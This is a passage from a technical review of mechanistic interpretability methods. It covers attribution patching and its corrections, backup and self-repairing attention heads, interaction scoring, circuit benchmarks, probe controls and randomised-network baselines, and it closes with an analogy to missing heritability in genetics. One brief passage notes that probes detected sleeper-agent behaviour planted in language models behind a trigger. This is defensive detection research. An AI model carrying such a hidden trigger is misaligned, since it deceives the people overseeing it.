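$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|},$$

the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. For $(a-1)^2$, the patch from 0 to 1 scores 0.5, and the estimate of −2 is indeed off by half of its own size. The patch from 0 to 2 scores 1, because the curvature cancels the whole estimate. Zhang and Wang use the score in a procedure they call Screen–Flag–Fix: run attribution patching on every component, flag those with a score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, and correct only the flagged ones.

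The correction can fail even when the score is high. The saturated key from the earlier example has a score of about 4, so the procedure would flag it, but the correction only changes the predicted drop from 0.02 to 0.10, while the true drop is 0.88. It is hard to predict a bend in a curve from information about a single point some distance away. A ReLU that receives −1 and would receive 2 after patching is the extreme case, because all its derivatives at −1 are zero.

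For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each one:

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right],\qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. With five steps, the predicted drop for the saturated key is 0.92, within 5% of the true value.

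Tests of the method covered GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the factual task, it completes a statement of fact. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

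| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
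| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

Five correction steps take as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients. With those settings, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. The dashes are there because applying integrated gradients to one head at a time would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on Llama-3.1-8B.

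In GPT-2, the twelfth attention head in the fifth layer detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would miss it. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, and a single correction moves it up to 12th.

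The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. With enough steps, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both converge on the exact effect, yet both still have errors of about 40% on Gemma-2-2B. More steps also didn't help on Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, where integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. The remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature along the path, perhaps a difference between how Zhang and Wang computed the estimates and how they computed the reference effects.

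The reliability score also produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. It flagged 40% of components in that test and 7% in another test on the same model. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. But $\tilde{R}$ is the one-step correction divided by the estimate, so anyone who has computed the score already has that correction. The saving makes more sense for the multi-step version.

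### Learning from a few exact measurements

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang published a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, that does not use second derivatives. They noticed that on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of components and shifts every other estimate by the sample's median error. It uses the rest of a fixed budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

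With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP's average error on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B was 17–26% lower than that of patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same computing time. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reduction was 14–18%. Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This lowered the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual prompts but raised it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

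This makes the scores more accurate on average, but it does little to find components that attribution patching has missed. Every unmeasured component gets the same shift, so their order doesn't change, and the extra patching goes to components that already have high estimates. If a neuron has a large effect but an estimate near zero, a random sample of 64 from a layer of 14,336 neurons has less than a 0.5% chance of including it. Zhang and colleagues report that both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on single prompts, so such neurons may be rare in their tasks.

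### Components that back each other up

All these methods approximate the effect of patching one component at a time. That effect can be zero even for a component that matters. Suppose the output is $y = \max(a, b)$ and both activations are 1. Removing either one leaves $y = 1$ because the other is still active, but removing both takes $y$ to 0. One-at-a-time patching therefore gives both components a score of zero, even though together they produce the entire output.

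A better derivative can't help, and can even make matters worse, because the quantity it approximates, the drop in output when a component is removed, is already misleading. If $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, the gradient attributes the whole output to $a$ and predicts that removing it would lower the output by 1.1. The exact drop is only 0.1, so an accurate correction would lower the score of the component that sets the output.

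Language models contain this kind of redundancy. The first known case is in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022. The circuit's last step relies mainly on three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other "backup" heads took over part of the copying.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this more broadly in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the predicted word's score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the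 total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

The later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. An attention layer that contributes 10 points would then appear to contribute about 3.

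Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused the backup behaviour, since randomly disabling units favours networks with redundant components. But the Chinchilla model showed the same behaviour after training without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components even without dropout.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) removed the name movers and measured how each later head's contribution changed. Two "negative" heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, accounted for 39% of the repair, so part of what looks like backup is reduced suppression. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) patched single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly repairs the loss of many later-layer heads. It even found some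 repair for heads in the last layer. No attention or feed-forward block comes after those heads, so the repair must come from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model scores the next word.

Because repair is partial, single ablations still give some information about a component's importance, but they can rank components in the wrong order. If a head contributes 10 and repair restores 70% of that when the head is ablated, its measured effect is 3, so it would rank below a head with no backup that contributes 4. Direct effects avoid this problem and take little compute to measure for every component, but they miss components that work only by passing information to later ones.

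These measurements date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Work since 2025 has focused more on the consequences for attribution. Edin and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the softmax compensates for changes in attention weights. When the weight on one token drops, the weights on others rise, and if those tokens carry similar information, the output hardly changes. Their method, GIM, modifies the backward pass to remove this effect from the gradient.

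Zhang and Wang found that GIM matched exact patching of single heads significantly less well than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks, although it did better in a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M. They conclude that GIM serves a different purpose. Exact patching includes the effects of any repair, so a method that ignores repair should disagree with it. Comparing the two can't show which better describes what the components do in the intact network.

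*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines a related kind of repair, in which a language model recovers from corrupted input. It tests whether particular heads are responsible by substituting uniform attention for the attention patterns of random groups of four or six heads in a layer, or of all eight.

### Scoring sets of components

Detecting backups requires removing components together. Let $v(S)$ be the change in output when a researcher removes the set $S$. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

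$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}).$$

For $\max(a,b)$ with both at 1, this is $-1 - 0 - 0 = -1$, so the whole effect is an interaction. (Geneticists call the corresponding dependence between variants epistasis.) For larger sets, the interaction subtracts everything that smaller sets already explain:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

A Shapley value instead divides the joint effect among the components by averaging the change from removing each one over all possible removal orders. In the example, removing $a$ first changes nothing and removing it second changes the result by −1, so $a$ and $b$ each get −1/2. These values show that both components matter, but not that they are substitutes. Shapley interaction indices keep that information by applying similar averaging to pairs and larger sets.

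Random subsets give a cheaper version of this averaging. Kramár and colleagues used them as a baseline. They patch each component with probability $p$, then compare the average effect of subsets that contain component $n$ with that of subsets that don't. If only pairs interact, the expected difference is

$$v(\{n\}) + p\sum_{n'\neq n} I(n,n').$$

They treat the second term as a bias because they want to know the effect of patching $n$ alone. For components that back each other up, however, the second term is the useful one. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is $-p$, so patching half of the components at a time gives both $a$ and $b$ a score of −0.5. The score gets closer to zero as more components do the same job. With $k$ interchangeable components, removing one matters only if the other $k-1$ are also removed, so its score is $-p^{k-1}$. For four components and $p =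 0.1$, that is −0.001.

Such a score still doesn't identify which components belong together, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A researcher could test all the pairs, but there are $2^{144}$ subsets altogether, or about $2\times10^{43}$, and each additional head doubles the number.

SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the search by assuming that few interactions are large and that each involves few components. It writes the output as a sum over subsets. Let $s_i = 1$ if component $i$ is present and $-1$ if it is removed. For the example with $\max(a,b)$,

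$$y = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}s_1s_2.$$

With $n$ components there are $2^n$ possible terms, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It removes components in patterns chosen so that each measurement mixes many terms in a known way. If a mixture contains only one large term, an error-correcting code can identify the subset of components it belongs to. The number of measurements then depends mainly on how many large terms there are, not how many are possible. Kang and colleagues mostly applied SPEX to the words of a prompt. It could handle about a thousand words but still needed tens of thousands of model runs.

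ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues (2025), needs about a tenth as many runs. It also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a large set of components interacts, smaller sets within it usually have effects too. It removes random subsets of components, trains decision trees to predict the model's output from which components remain, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads as well as to words, and found interactions between heads within and across layers.

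Neither method would solve every problem in this section. A model with many small interactions violates the sparsity assumption, and a thousand components is far fewer than the billions of neuron activations in a large model. Both methods also treat a component as either present or absent. If "absent" means an activation of 2 in the $(a-1)^2$ example, they too find no effect.

The hierarchy assumption fits backup components well, because the formula for $\max(a,b)$ has single-component terms alongside the pair term. It does not fit XOR, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two components is present, because the formula $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}s_1s_2$ has no single-component terms. SPEX can still find the pair, but ProxySPEX may well miss it, because decision trees split on one component at a time and neither component improves the prediction at the first split.

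## How to test for missed features

Researchers can count the features a method misses only in networks whose features they already know. For ordinary trained models, they use weaker tests. They compare linear probes with nonlinear ones, patch a random sample of the components that a method discarded, or check how much of the model's behaviour the remaining components reproduce.

### Networks with known circuits

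One way to test for missed features is to build a network whose computation is known in advance. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. A program might compute, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one feed-forward block marks every "x" and one attention head averages the marks. An attribution method that gives that head a low score has missed a known part of the computation.

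Compiled networks look very little like trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used them as blueprints for more realistic networks. They assigned some of the heads and feed-forward blocks in a larger transformer to the steps of the program, then trained the transformer towards three goals. First, it has to give the right answers. Second, replacing an assigned component's activation with its activation on another input has to affect the output just as the same swap would in the blueprint. Third, doing this to an unassigned component must not change the output. Without the third goal, unassigned components ended up carrying out part of the program.

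In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the errors three methods made on the 16 main InterpBench networks. Their own method, CircuitLasso, uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most of the regression weights to zero. The other two methods are attribution patching applied to connections, with and without integrated gradients.

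| Method | True connections found | Missed per circuit | Wrongly added per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 30% | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 49% | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| CircuitLasso | 40% | 1.90 | 0.44 |

These circuits are tiny, with two to eight connections each and 53 in total, yet the methods missed at least half of the connections. Misses made up 72–81% of all errors. If a connection is equally likely to be present or absent, and we ignore false alarms, failing to find it with the best of these methods raises the probability that it is absent to only about 66%.

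The rates depend on each method's cut-off for keeping connections, since a looser cut-off includes more true connections but also more false ones. Integrated gradients also missed exactly one connection in each of the nine circuits that have only two, which suggests a problem with the cut-off or with one type of connection.

Nonlinearity explains few of CircuitLasso's misses. A version that can fit nonlinear relations made 33 errors across the 16 circuits, compared with about 38 for the linear version. CircuitLasso also averages each activation over all the tokens of the input, which may well cause more of the misses than nonlinearity does.

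Yin and colleagues think spurious connections are generally a bigger problem in practice than missed ones. That makes sense if the aim is a readable diagram, but missed connections matter more to someone who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism.

### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

Gupta and colleagues compared their InterpBench networks with networks trained normally on the same tasks and found that the weights had similar distributions. They also ran automatic circuit discovery on 11 tasks, ablated everything it left out of the circuit, and measured the remaining accuracy. The InterpBench networks' results were closer to those of the normally trained networks than the compiled networks' results were.

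But InterpBench leaves out most of what makes features hard to find. Each network does one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The training also penalises any unassigned component that affects the output, which should prevent backup heads like those in GPT-2. Finding every circuit in InterpBench would therefore be very little evidence that a method can find distributed features.

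The benchmark may also be too hard in one respect. In the 2024 tests, plain attribution patching did badly, while integrated gradients did about as well as automatic circuit discovery, which measures the effect of each patch directly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. They argue that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the largest language models, but that doesn't follow if the method failed because this particular training made the gradients so small.

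Even the planted ground truth may be slightly wrong. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some unassigned components affected the output. The problem is worse for ordinary transformers, for which there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

Planting a behaviour in a full-sized language model is closer to a real audit. The 2024 sleeper-agent probes detected such a behaviour almost perfectly. But a behaviour fine-tuned into a model with one conspicuous trigger may be easier to detect than a tendency that develops over the whole of training. The BlueDot puzzle has the opposite bias, because BlueDot deliberately chose an encoding of "country" that linear probes would miss. The miss rate on planted features applies to natural ones only if the planted features have the same mix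 of encodings as those learned in ordinary training, and nobody knows that mix.

A test with few planted features also can't rule out a low miss rate. A method that finds all of 50 planted features could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to about 6% of features of the same kind.

### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

If a linear probe scores at chance and a nonlinear probe scores well on fresh examples, the linear probe has missed information that the activations contain. The usual objection is that the nonlinear probe may have computed the feature instead of reading it, as probably happened with disc colour in OthelloGPT. In the extreme case, a probe as capable as a language model could work out a review's sentiment from the raw text, which contains at least as much information about the review as any layer does.

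Some researchers therefore want probes to be as simple as possible. Others argue from information theory that richer probes reveal more of what a representation stores, as Lee and Kondor (2026) recount in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. The two groups are partly answering different questions. The strongest available probe is suited to testing whether information is present at all, but not to testing whether the network has already put it into a convenient form.

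Random labels measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, say 0 for "table" and 1 for "river", and trains the probe to predict it. A probe that predicts these labels in new sentences must have learned them word by word, so its score on the real labels matters only to the extent that it is higher. A different control shuffles the labels separately for every example. No probe can predict those labels on fresh data, so a good score would point to a mistake, such as test examples leaking into the training set.

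A second control trains the same kind of probe on a randomised network. The nonlinear probes on OthelloGPT passed this control easily, but passing it doesn't show whether the network or the probe did the last step of computing the feature.

Researchers can also limit the probe's capacity, for instance by giving it fewer hidden units. A limited probe is less likely to compute the feature itself, but more likely to miss a complicated code. An ordinary nonlinear probe failed to decode the onion code even without this limit.

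Intervention is the strongest control. If a researcher edits the activations to flip the probe's output and the network's output changes to match, the network uses the information. The network may still use that information in a different form from the one the probe reads, as OthelloGPT did.

### Which nonlinear probes?

The choice of nonlinear probe is usually a matter of habit. Lee and Kondor try to derive it from a symmetry. Suppose two models give every possible next word the same score on every input. These scores are weighted sums of the activations in the final layer. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, the final layers of the two models can then differ only by an affine map,

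$$h' = Ah + b,$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Since the models behave identically, a family of probes shouldn't find a property in one and miss it in the other. Whenever the family contains a probe $f(h)$, it should therefore also contain $f(Ah + b)$. To keep the probes simple, Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a linear space with a finite number of coefficients.

The only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. In one dimension, for example, shifting and stretching a quadratic gives another quadratic, but doing the same to a sine wave or a ReLU gives infinitely many functions that no finite set of coefficients can cover.

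A polynomial probe of degree 1 is a linear probe. Degree 2 adds squares and products, which is enough to detect the band in the middle of a bell curve, the XOR of two bits, and BlueDot's "country". Some features need a higher degree. For example, telling odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones when the months are arranged around a circle takes degree 6.

A full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a cheaper version,

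$$f(h) = \alpha\,(v_1 \cdot h + b_1)(v_2 \cdot h + b_2) + w \cdot h + c,$$

which has about 12,300. On a task about agreement between tokens, it raised the AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear probes in Pythia models of several sizes. The task probably suits it, because a product of two signs is positive exactly when they agree.

The symmetry argument covers only the final layer, but most probing is done on earlier layers. The theorem also doesn't uniquely select the simpler probe. Adding two probes of this form generally gives one that needs two products, so the family isn't a linear space. If a family only needs to be stable under affine maps, small ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden units also qualify.

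### When any network matches any algorithm

Intervention tests also provide little evidence if the researcher allows too much flexibility in how activations are interpreted. In causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that changing the activations has the same effect as the corresponding change to the variables. Researchers usually require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm.

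They also tested this on the indirect-object task. Their maps made language models with random weights respond to every swap as the algorithm predicts, a score of 100%, even though such models can't do the task.

Roughly, this works because a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation vector, the map can assign each vector whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can translate the new value back into a vector that makes the network give the required answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to produce different activations for different inputs and be able to output every answer.

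This makes some recent benchmark results hard to interpret. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, *MIB*, 2025) covers four tasks and five models. Part of it scores how well methods locate a given variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a linear subspace for the variable, did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements in a competition on the same benchmark later that year.

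Flexible maps may have scored higher because linear maps missed part of how the models encode the variable, or because the flexible maps supplied that part themselves. Running the winning methods on randomised copies of the models would be a good test. If they scored nearly as well there, the improvement would be weak evidence of how the trained models store the variable.

### Sampling the discarded components

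Attribution is easier to check for misses than probing because a network has a finite list of components but no such list of features. A researcher can randomly sample the components that scored low, patch them exactly, and see whether any of them matter.

If a share $q$ of the discarded components have large effects, the probability that $n$ random draws all miss them is about $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is 4.9%. So if none of 300 draws has a large effect, the share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly $3/n$ in general. If one of the 300 does have a large effect, the list of important components was incomplete, but the 95% confidence interval for the share is still wide, from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

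Even 1% of the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár and colleagues counted for Chinchilla 70B is 27 million. If only ten of the 2.7 billion mattered, 300 random draws would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including any of them. It would take roughly 800 million draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Kramár and colleagues' diagnostic for AtP\* gets more information from each run. They set aside the highest-scoring components (1,024 in their tests) and estimate the effect of each remaining component by patching random subsets, as in their baseline method. They then use a statistical test to find which effect sizes the data rule out for each component. The overall bound is the smallest effect size they can rule out for every remaining component.

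The component whose estimate is most inflated by chance therefore sets the bound. Suppose 10,000 components each have an effect of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, in equal numbers, and each has a 1% chance of being in any subset. After 10,000 runs, each component has been in about 100 subsets, and its estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.1. Chance alone will push the largest of the 10,000 estimates to about 0.48. The bound at 95% confidence is then about 0.65, more than six times the true size of any effect. With 40,000 runs, it would be about 0.37.

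On a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues' bound revealed the largest real miss fairly early. In a test over many prompts, where there was no large miss, the bound kept shrinking as they added runs. The diagnostic also took much less compute in that test than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt.

These methods all work poorly for components that back each other up, as in the earlier $\max(a, b)$ example. Sampling components one at a time would never reveal them. If each component has a 1% chance of inclusion, random subsets contain both in only one run out of 10,000, and each component's expected score is a hundredth of their joint effect. Kramár and colleagues' method assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

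A bound on average effects also can't rule out components that matter on very few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded only to one particular name.

### How much of the behaviour is left over

Instead of patching a few of the discarded components, a researcher can ablate all of them at once. If the model still does the task, the components that remain are a faithful circuit. Let $m(S)$ be the model's performance when only the set $S$ is intact, $M$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the empty set. A common score for a circuit $C$ is

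$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

which is 1 if the circuit reproduces the whole behaviour. Completeness concerns the other half of the model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the discarded components shouldn't be able to do any of the task by themselves, and $F(M \setminus C)$ should be close to zero.

Neither score is reliable on its own, and sometimes both fail. In the table, $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal 1, ablation sets them to zero, and a method has found only $a$.

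| Output | Score of the circuit | Score of the discarded components |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $ab$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a + b - c$ | 1 | 0 |

For $\max(a, b)$, the circuit is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out half of the mechanism. A circuit containing only $b$ would be equally faithful, so two researchers could publish circuits with nothing in common and both pass the test. The second score reveals the omission for $\max(a, b)$, and the first score reveals it for $ab$.

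In the last row, the method misses two components, but both scores are perfect because the components' effects cancel. This could also happen in GPT-2, which has negative heads. A circuit that omitted one name mover and a negative head of about the same strength could look complete.

A score below 1 shows that a circuit is missing something, but not how many components are missing. If a circuit explains 80% of a behaviour, the other 20% could come from one head or from thousands of neurons. Plotting the score against the size of the circuit helps distinguish these cases. If ten components produce all of the behaviour, the curve reaches 1 at ten components. If 1,000 components contribute equally and their effects add up, any 100 of them reach only 0.1. The circuit part of MIB uses the area under such a curve. Attribution methods did well on it, as did methods that learn which components to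 switch off. Nobody knows the true circuits of the pretrained models in MIB, so this part measures how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour and doesn't count missed components directly.

The scores also depend on how the test is run. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the choice of replacement value in ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected components, including those the discovery method never identified. A circuit can then get credit for a connection that the method missed.

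*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested faithfulness on a larger scale, running four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. Even when two circuits had the same size, method and task, the worse one sometimes scored higher on faithfulness. The human-made reference circuits weren't reliable either. On a Python documentation-completion task, the reference scored only 34% on held-out examples, and several of the methods found circuits that did better.

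### Structure in random networks

More flexible probes and lower thresholds miss fewer features but produce more false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 50 of 1,000 irrelevant neurons.

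Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar results from neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all produced plausible findings in networks with random weights. As a remedy, they propose running the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and computing

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1},$$

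where $k$ is the number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network. A small $\hat{p}$ means that a random network would rarely do as well.

They compared linear probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 20 random copies of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a separate test on a small Pythia model, they randomised everything except the word embeddings and predicted where places are on the map. The embeddings alone contained some of this information, and the trained model clearly beat the randomised ones only in its final layers.

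BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result, because the test itself can miss features. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 4.8%, so at the usual 5% level the trained network fails if even one copy matches or beats it by chance. A 1% level requires at least 99 copies.

The salmon is also an imperfect comparison because its brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random network does contain information about its input, as the untrained copy of DINOv3 did. If a probe finds sentiment in a random network, the information is there, but training did not put it there. A comparison with random copies therefore corrects only the mistake of crediting training for the information.

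## What genetic association studies detect and miss

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests so many variants that it needs a very strict threshold to limit false positives. This threshold also makes it miss most of the variants that affect a typical trait. Geneticists can estimate how much they are missing because the resemblance between relatives gives a separate estimate of the total genetic contribution to the trait.

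### One variant at a time

A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, usually by a single letter (a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP). People inherit one copy of nearly every stretch of DNA from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. For each variant in turn, a GWAS fits the regression

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma \cdot c_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

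where $y_i$ is person $i$'s trait, such as height, $x_i$ is the number of copies they carry, $c_i$ lists things to adjust for, such as age, sex and ancestry, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. The slope $\beta$ estimates the average change in the trait per extra copy.

The usual threshold for an association is a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 5% divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants. If a variant explains a share $r^2$ of the variation in a trait, its test statistic in a sample of $N$ people is about $Nr^2$, which has to exceed about 30 to pass the threshold. A variant that explains 0.01% of the variation therefore has only an even chance of passing in a study of 300,000 people.

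Studies are now larger. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 traits in 452,618 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database, and found 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones. The largest study of height has more than five million participants.

A polygenic score adds the results up into a prediction for one person:

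$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j \hat\beta_j x_{ij}.$$

People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium, so simply adding up the variants' effects would count the same signal several times. Most methods adjust the weights to correct for this, but the result is still a weighted sum, with no terms for combinations of variants.

### Missing heritability

Geneticists divide the variance of a trait in a population into parts:

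$$V_P = V_A + V_D + V_I + V_E.$$

$V_A$ is the additive variance, the part that the best weighted sum of variant counts explains. $V_D$ comes from dominance, where the effect of one copy is not halfway between the effects of none and two. $V_I$ comes from epistasis, or interactions between variants. $V_E$ covers the environment, chance and measurement error. Narrow-sense heritability is $V_A/V_P$, and broad-sense heritability is $(V_A + V_D + V_I)/V_P$. Both describe differences between people in a particular population, so they can change when the environment does.

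The classic estimates of heritability come from twins. Identical twins share all their variants, and fraternal twins share half of those that differ between people. If genetic effects are additive and both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, narrow-sense heritability is twice the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins, $2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$.

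Early genome-wide association studies (GWAS) explained far less variation in traits than family studies attributed to genes, a gap that became known as missing heritability. Family studies put the heritability of height at 80% or more. By 2014, a large GWAS of height had found 697 significant locations in the genome, but together they explained only 16% of the variance, as Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) recount in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*.

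There are two gaps here. The first is between how much trait variation the significant variants explain and how much all measured variants explain together. Geneticists can estimate the latter without identifying any of the variants, by checking whether unrelated people with slightly more similar genomes also have slightly more similar traits. Larger samples close this gap, and the study of five million people has essentially closed it for height. The second gap is between the estimate for all measured variants and the estimates from relatives. A larger sample makes the estimate for all measured variants more precise but doesn't tend to raise it, so this gap needs another explanation.

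### Signals across most of the genome

Much of the heritability that seemed to be missing came from common variants with effects too small to pass the threshold. Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height. Most of these have no effect themselves and are only correlated with a nearby SNP that does. They estimated that about 3.8% cause differences in height, which amounts to more than 100,000 independent effects.

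SNPs tended to have the same direction of effect in the large study and in a smaller, independent one, even when their p-values were as high as 0.5, which a GWAS would ordinarily dismiss as noise. This agreement suggests that the weak signals were real. The median SNP was associated with a difference of 0.14 mm, compared with 1.43 mm for the significant SNPs. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 13 million people to have a 50% chance of detecting a 0.14 mm effect, even for a variant at the most favourable frequency.

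Like height, schizophrenia is influenced by much of the genome. An earlier analysis estimated that 71–100% of the genome's million-letter stretches contribute to its heritability. The signals are also only weakly concentrated in genes with an obvious connection to the disease. When Boyle and colleagues grouped genes by function, each group contributed to heritability roughly in proportion to its size, and the largest group, "protein binding", contributed the most.

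Their explanation is the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. Gene regulatory networks are so densely connected that nearly any gene active in the relevant cells has some effect on the core genes. Each of these peripheral genes has a very small effect on the trait, but there are so many that together they account for most of the heritability.

The evidence for the spread of signals is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Boyle and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis and acknowledge that little is known about how weak effects travel through regulatory networks. One observation in its favour is that rare variants with large effects on schizophrenia cluster in genes for the connections between neurons, as one would expect of core genes. The model doesn't require epistasis, because if each peripheral gene has only a small effect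 on the core genes, those effects will roughly add up.

### Why interacting genes can look additive

Suppose two variants are each present in a share $p$ of people, independently of each other, and a trait is their XOR, so it is 1 in people who have exactly one of them and 0 in everyone else. The first variant raises the trait by 1 in people who lack the second, and lowers it by 1 in people who have it. Its additive effect is the average over both groups:

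$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p.$$

Each variant has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so together they contribute an additive variance of $2p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$. A share $2p(1-p)$ of people have a trait value of 1, so the total variance is $2p(1-p)\,[1 - 2p(1-p)]$. The additive share is therefore

$$\frac{V_A}{V_A + V_I} = \frac{(1-2p)^2}{1 - 2p(1-p)}.$$

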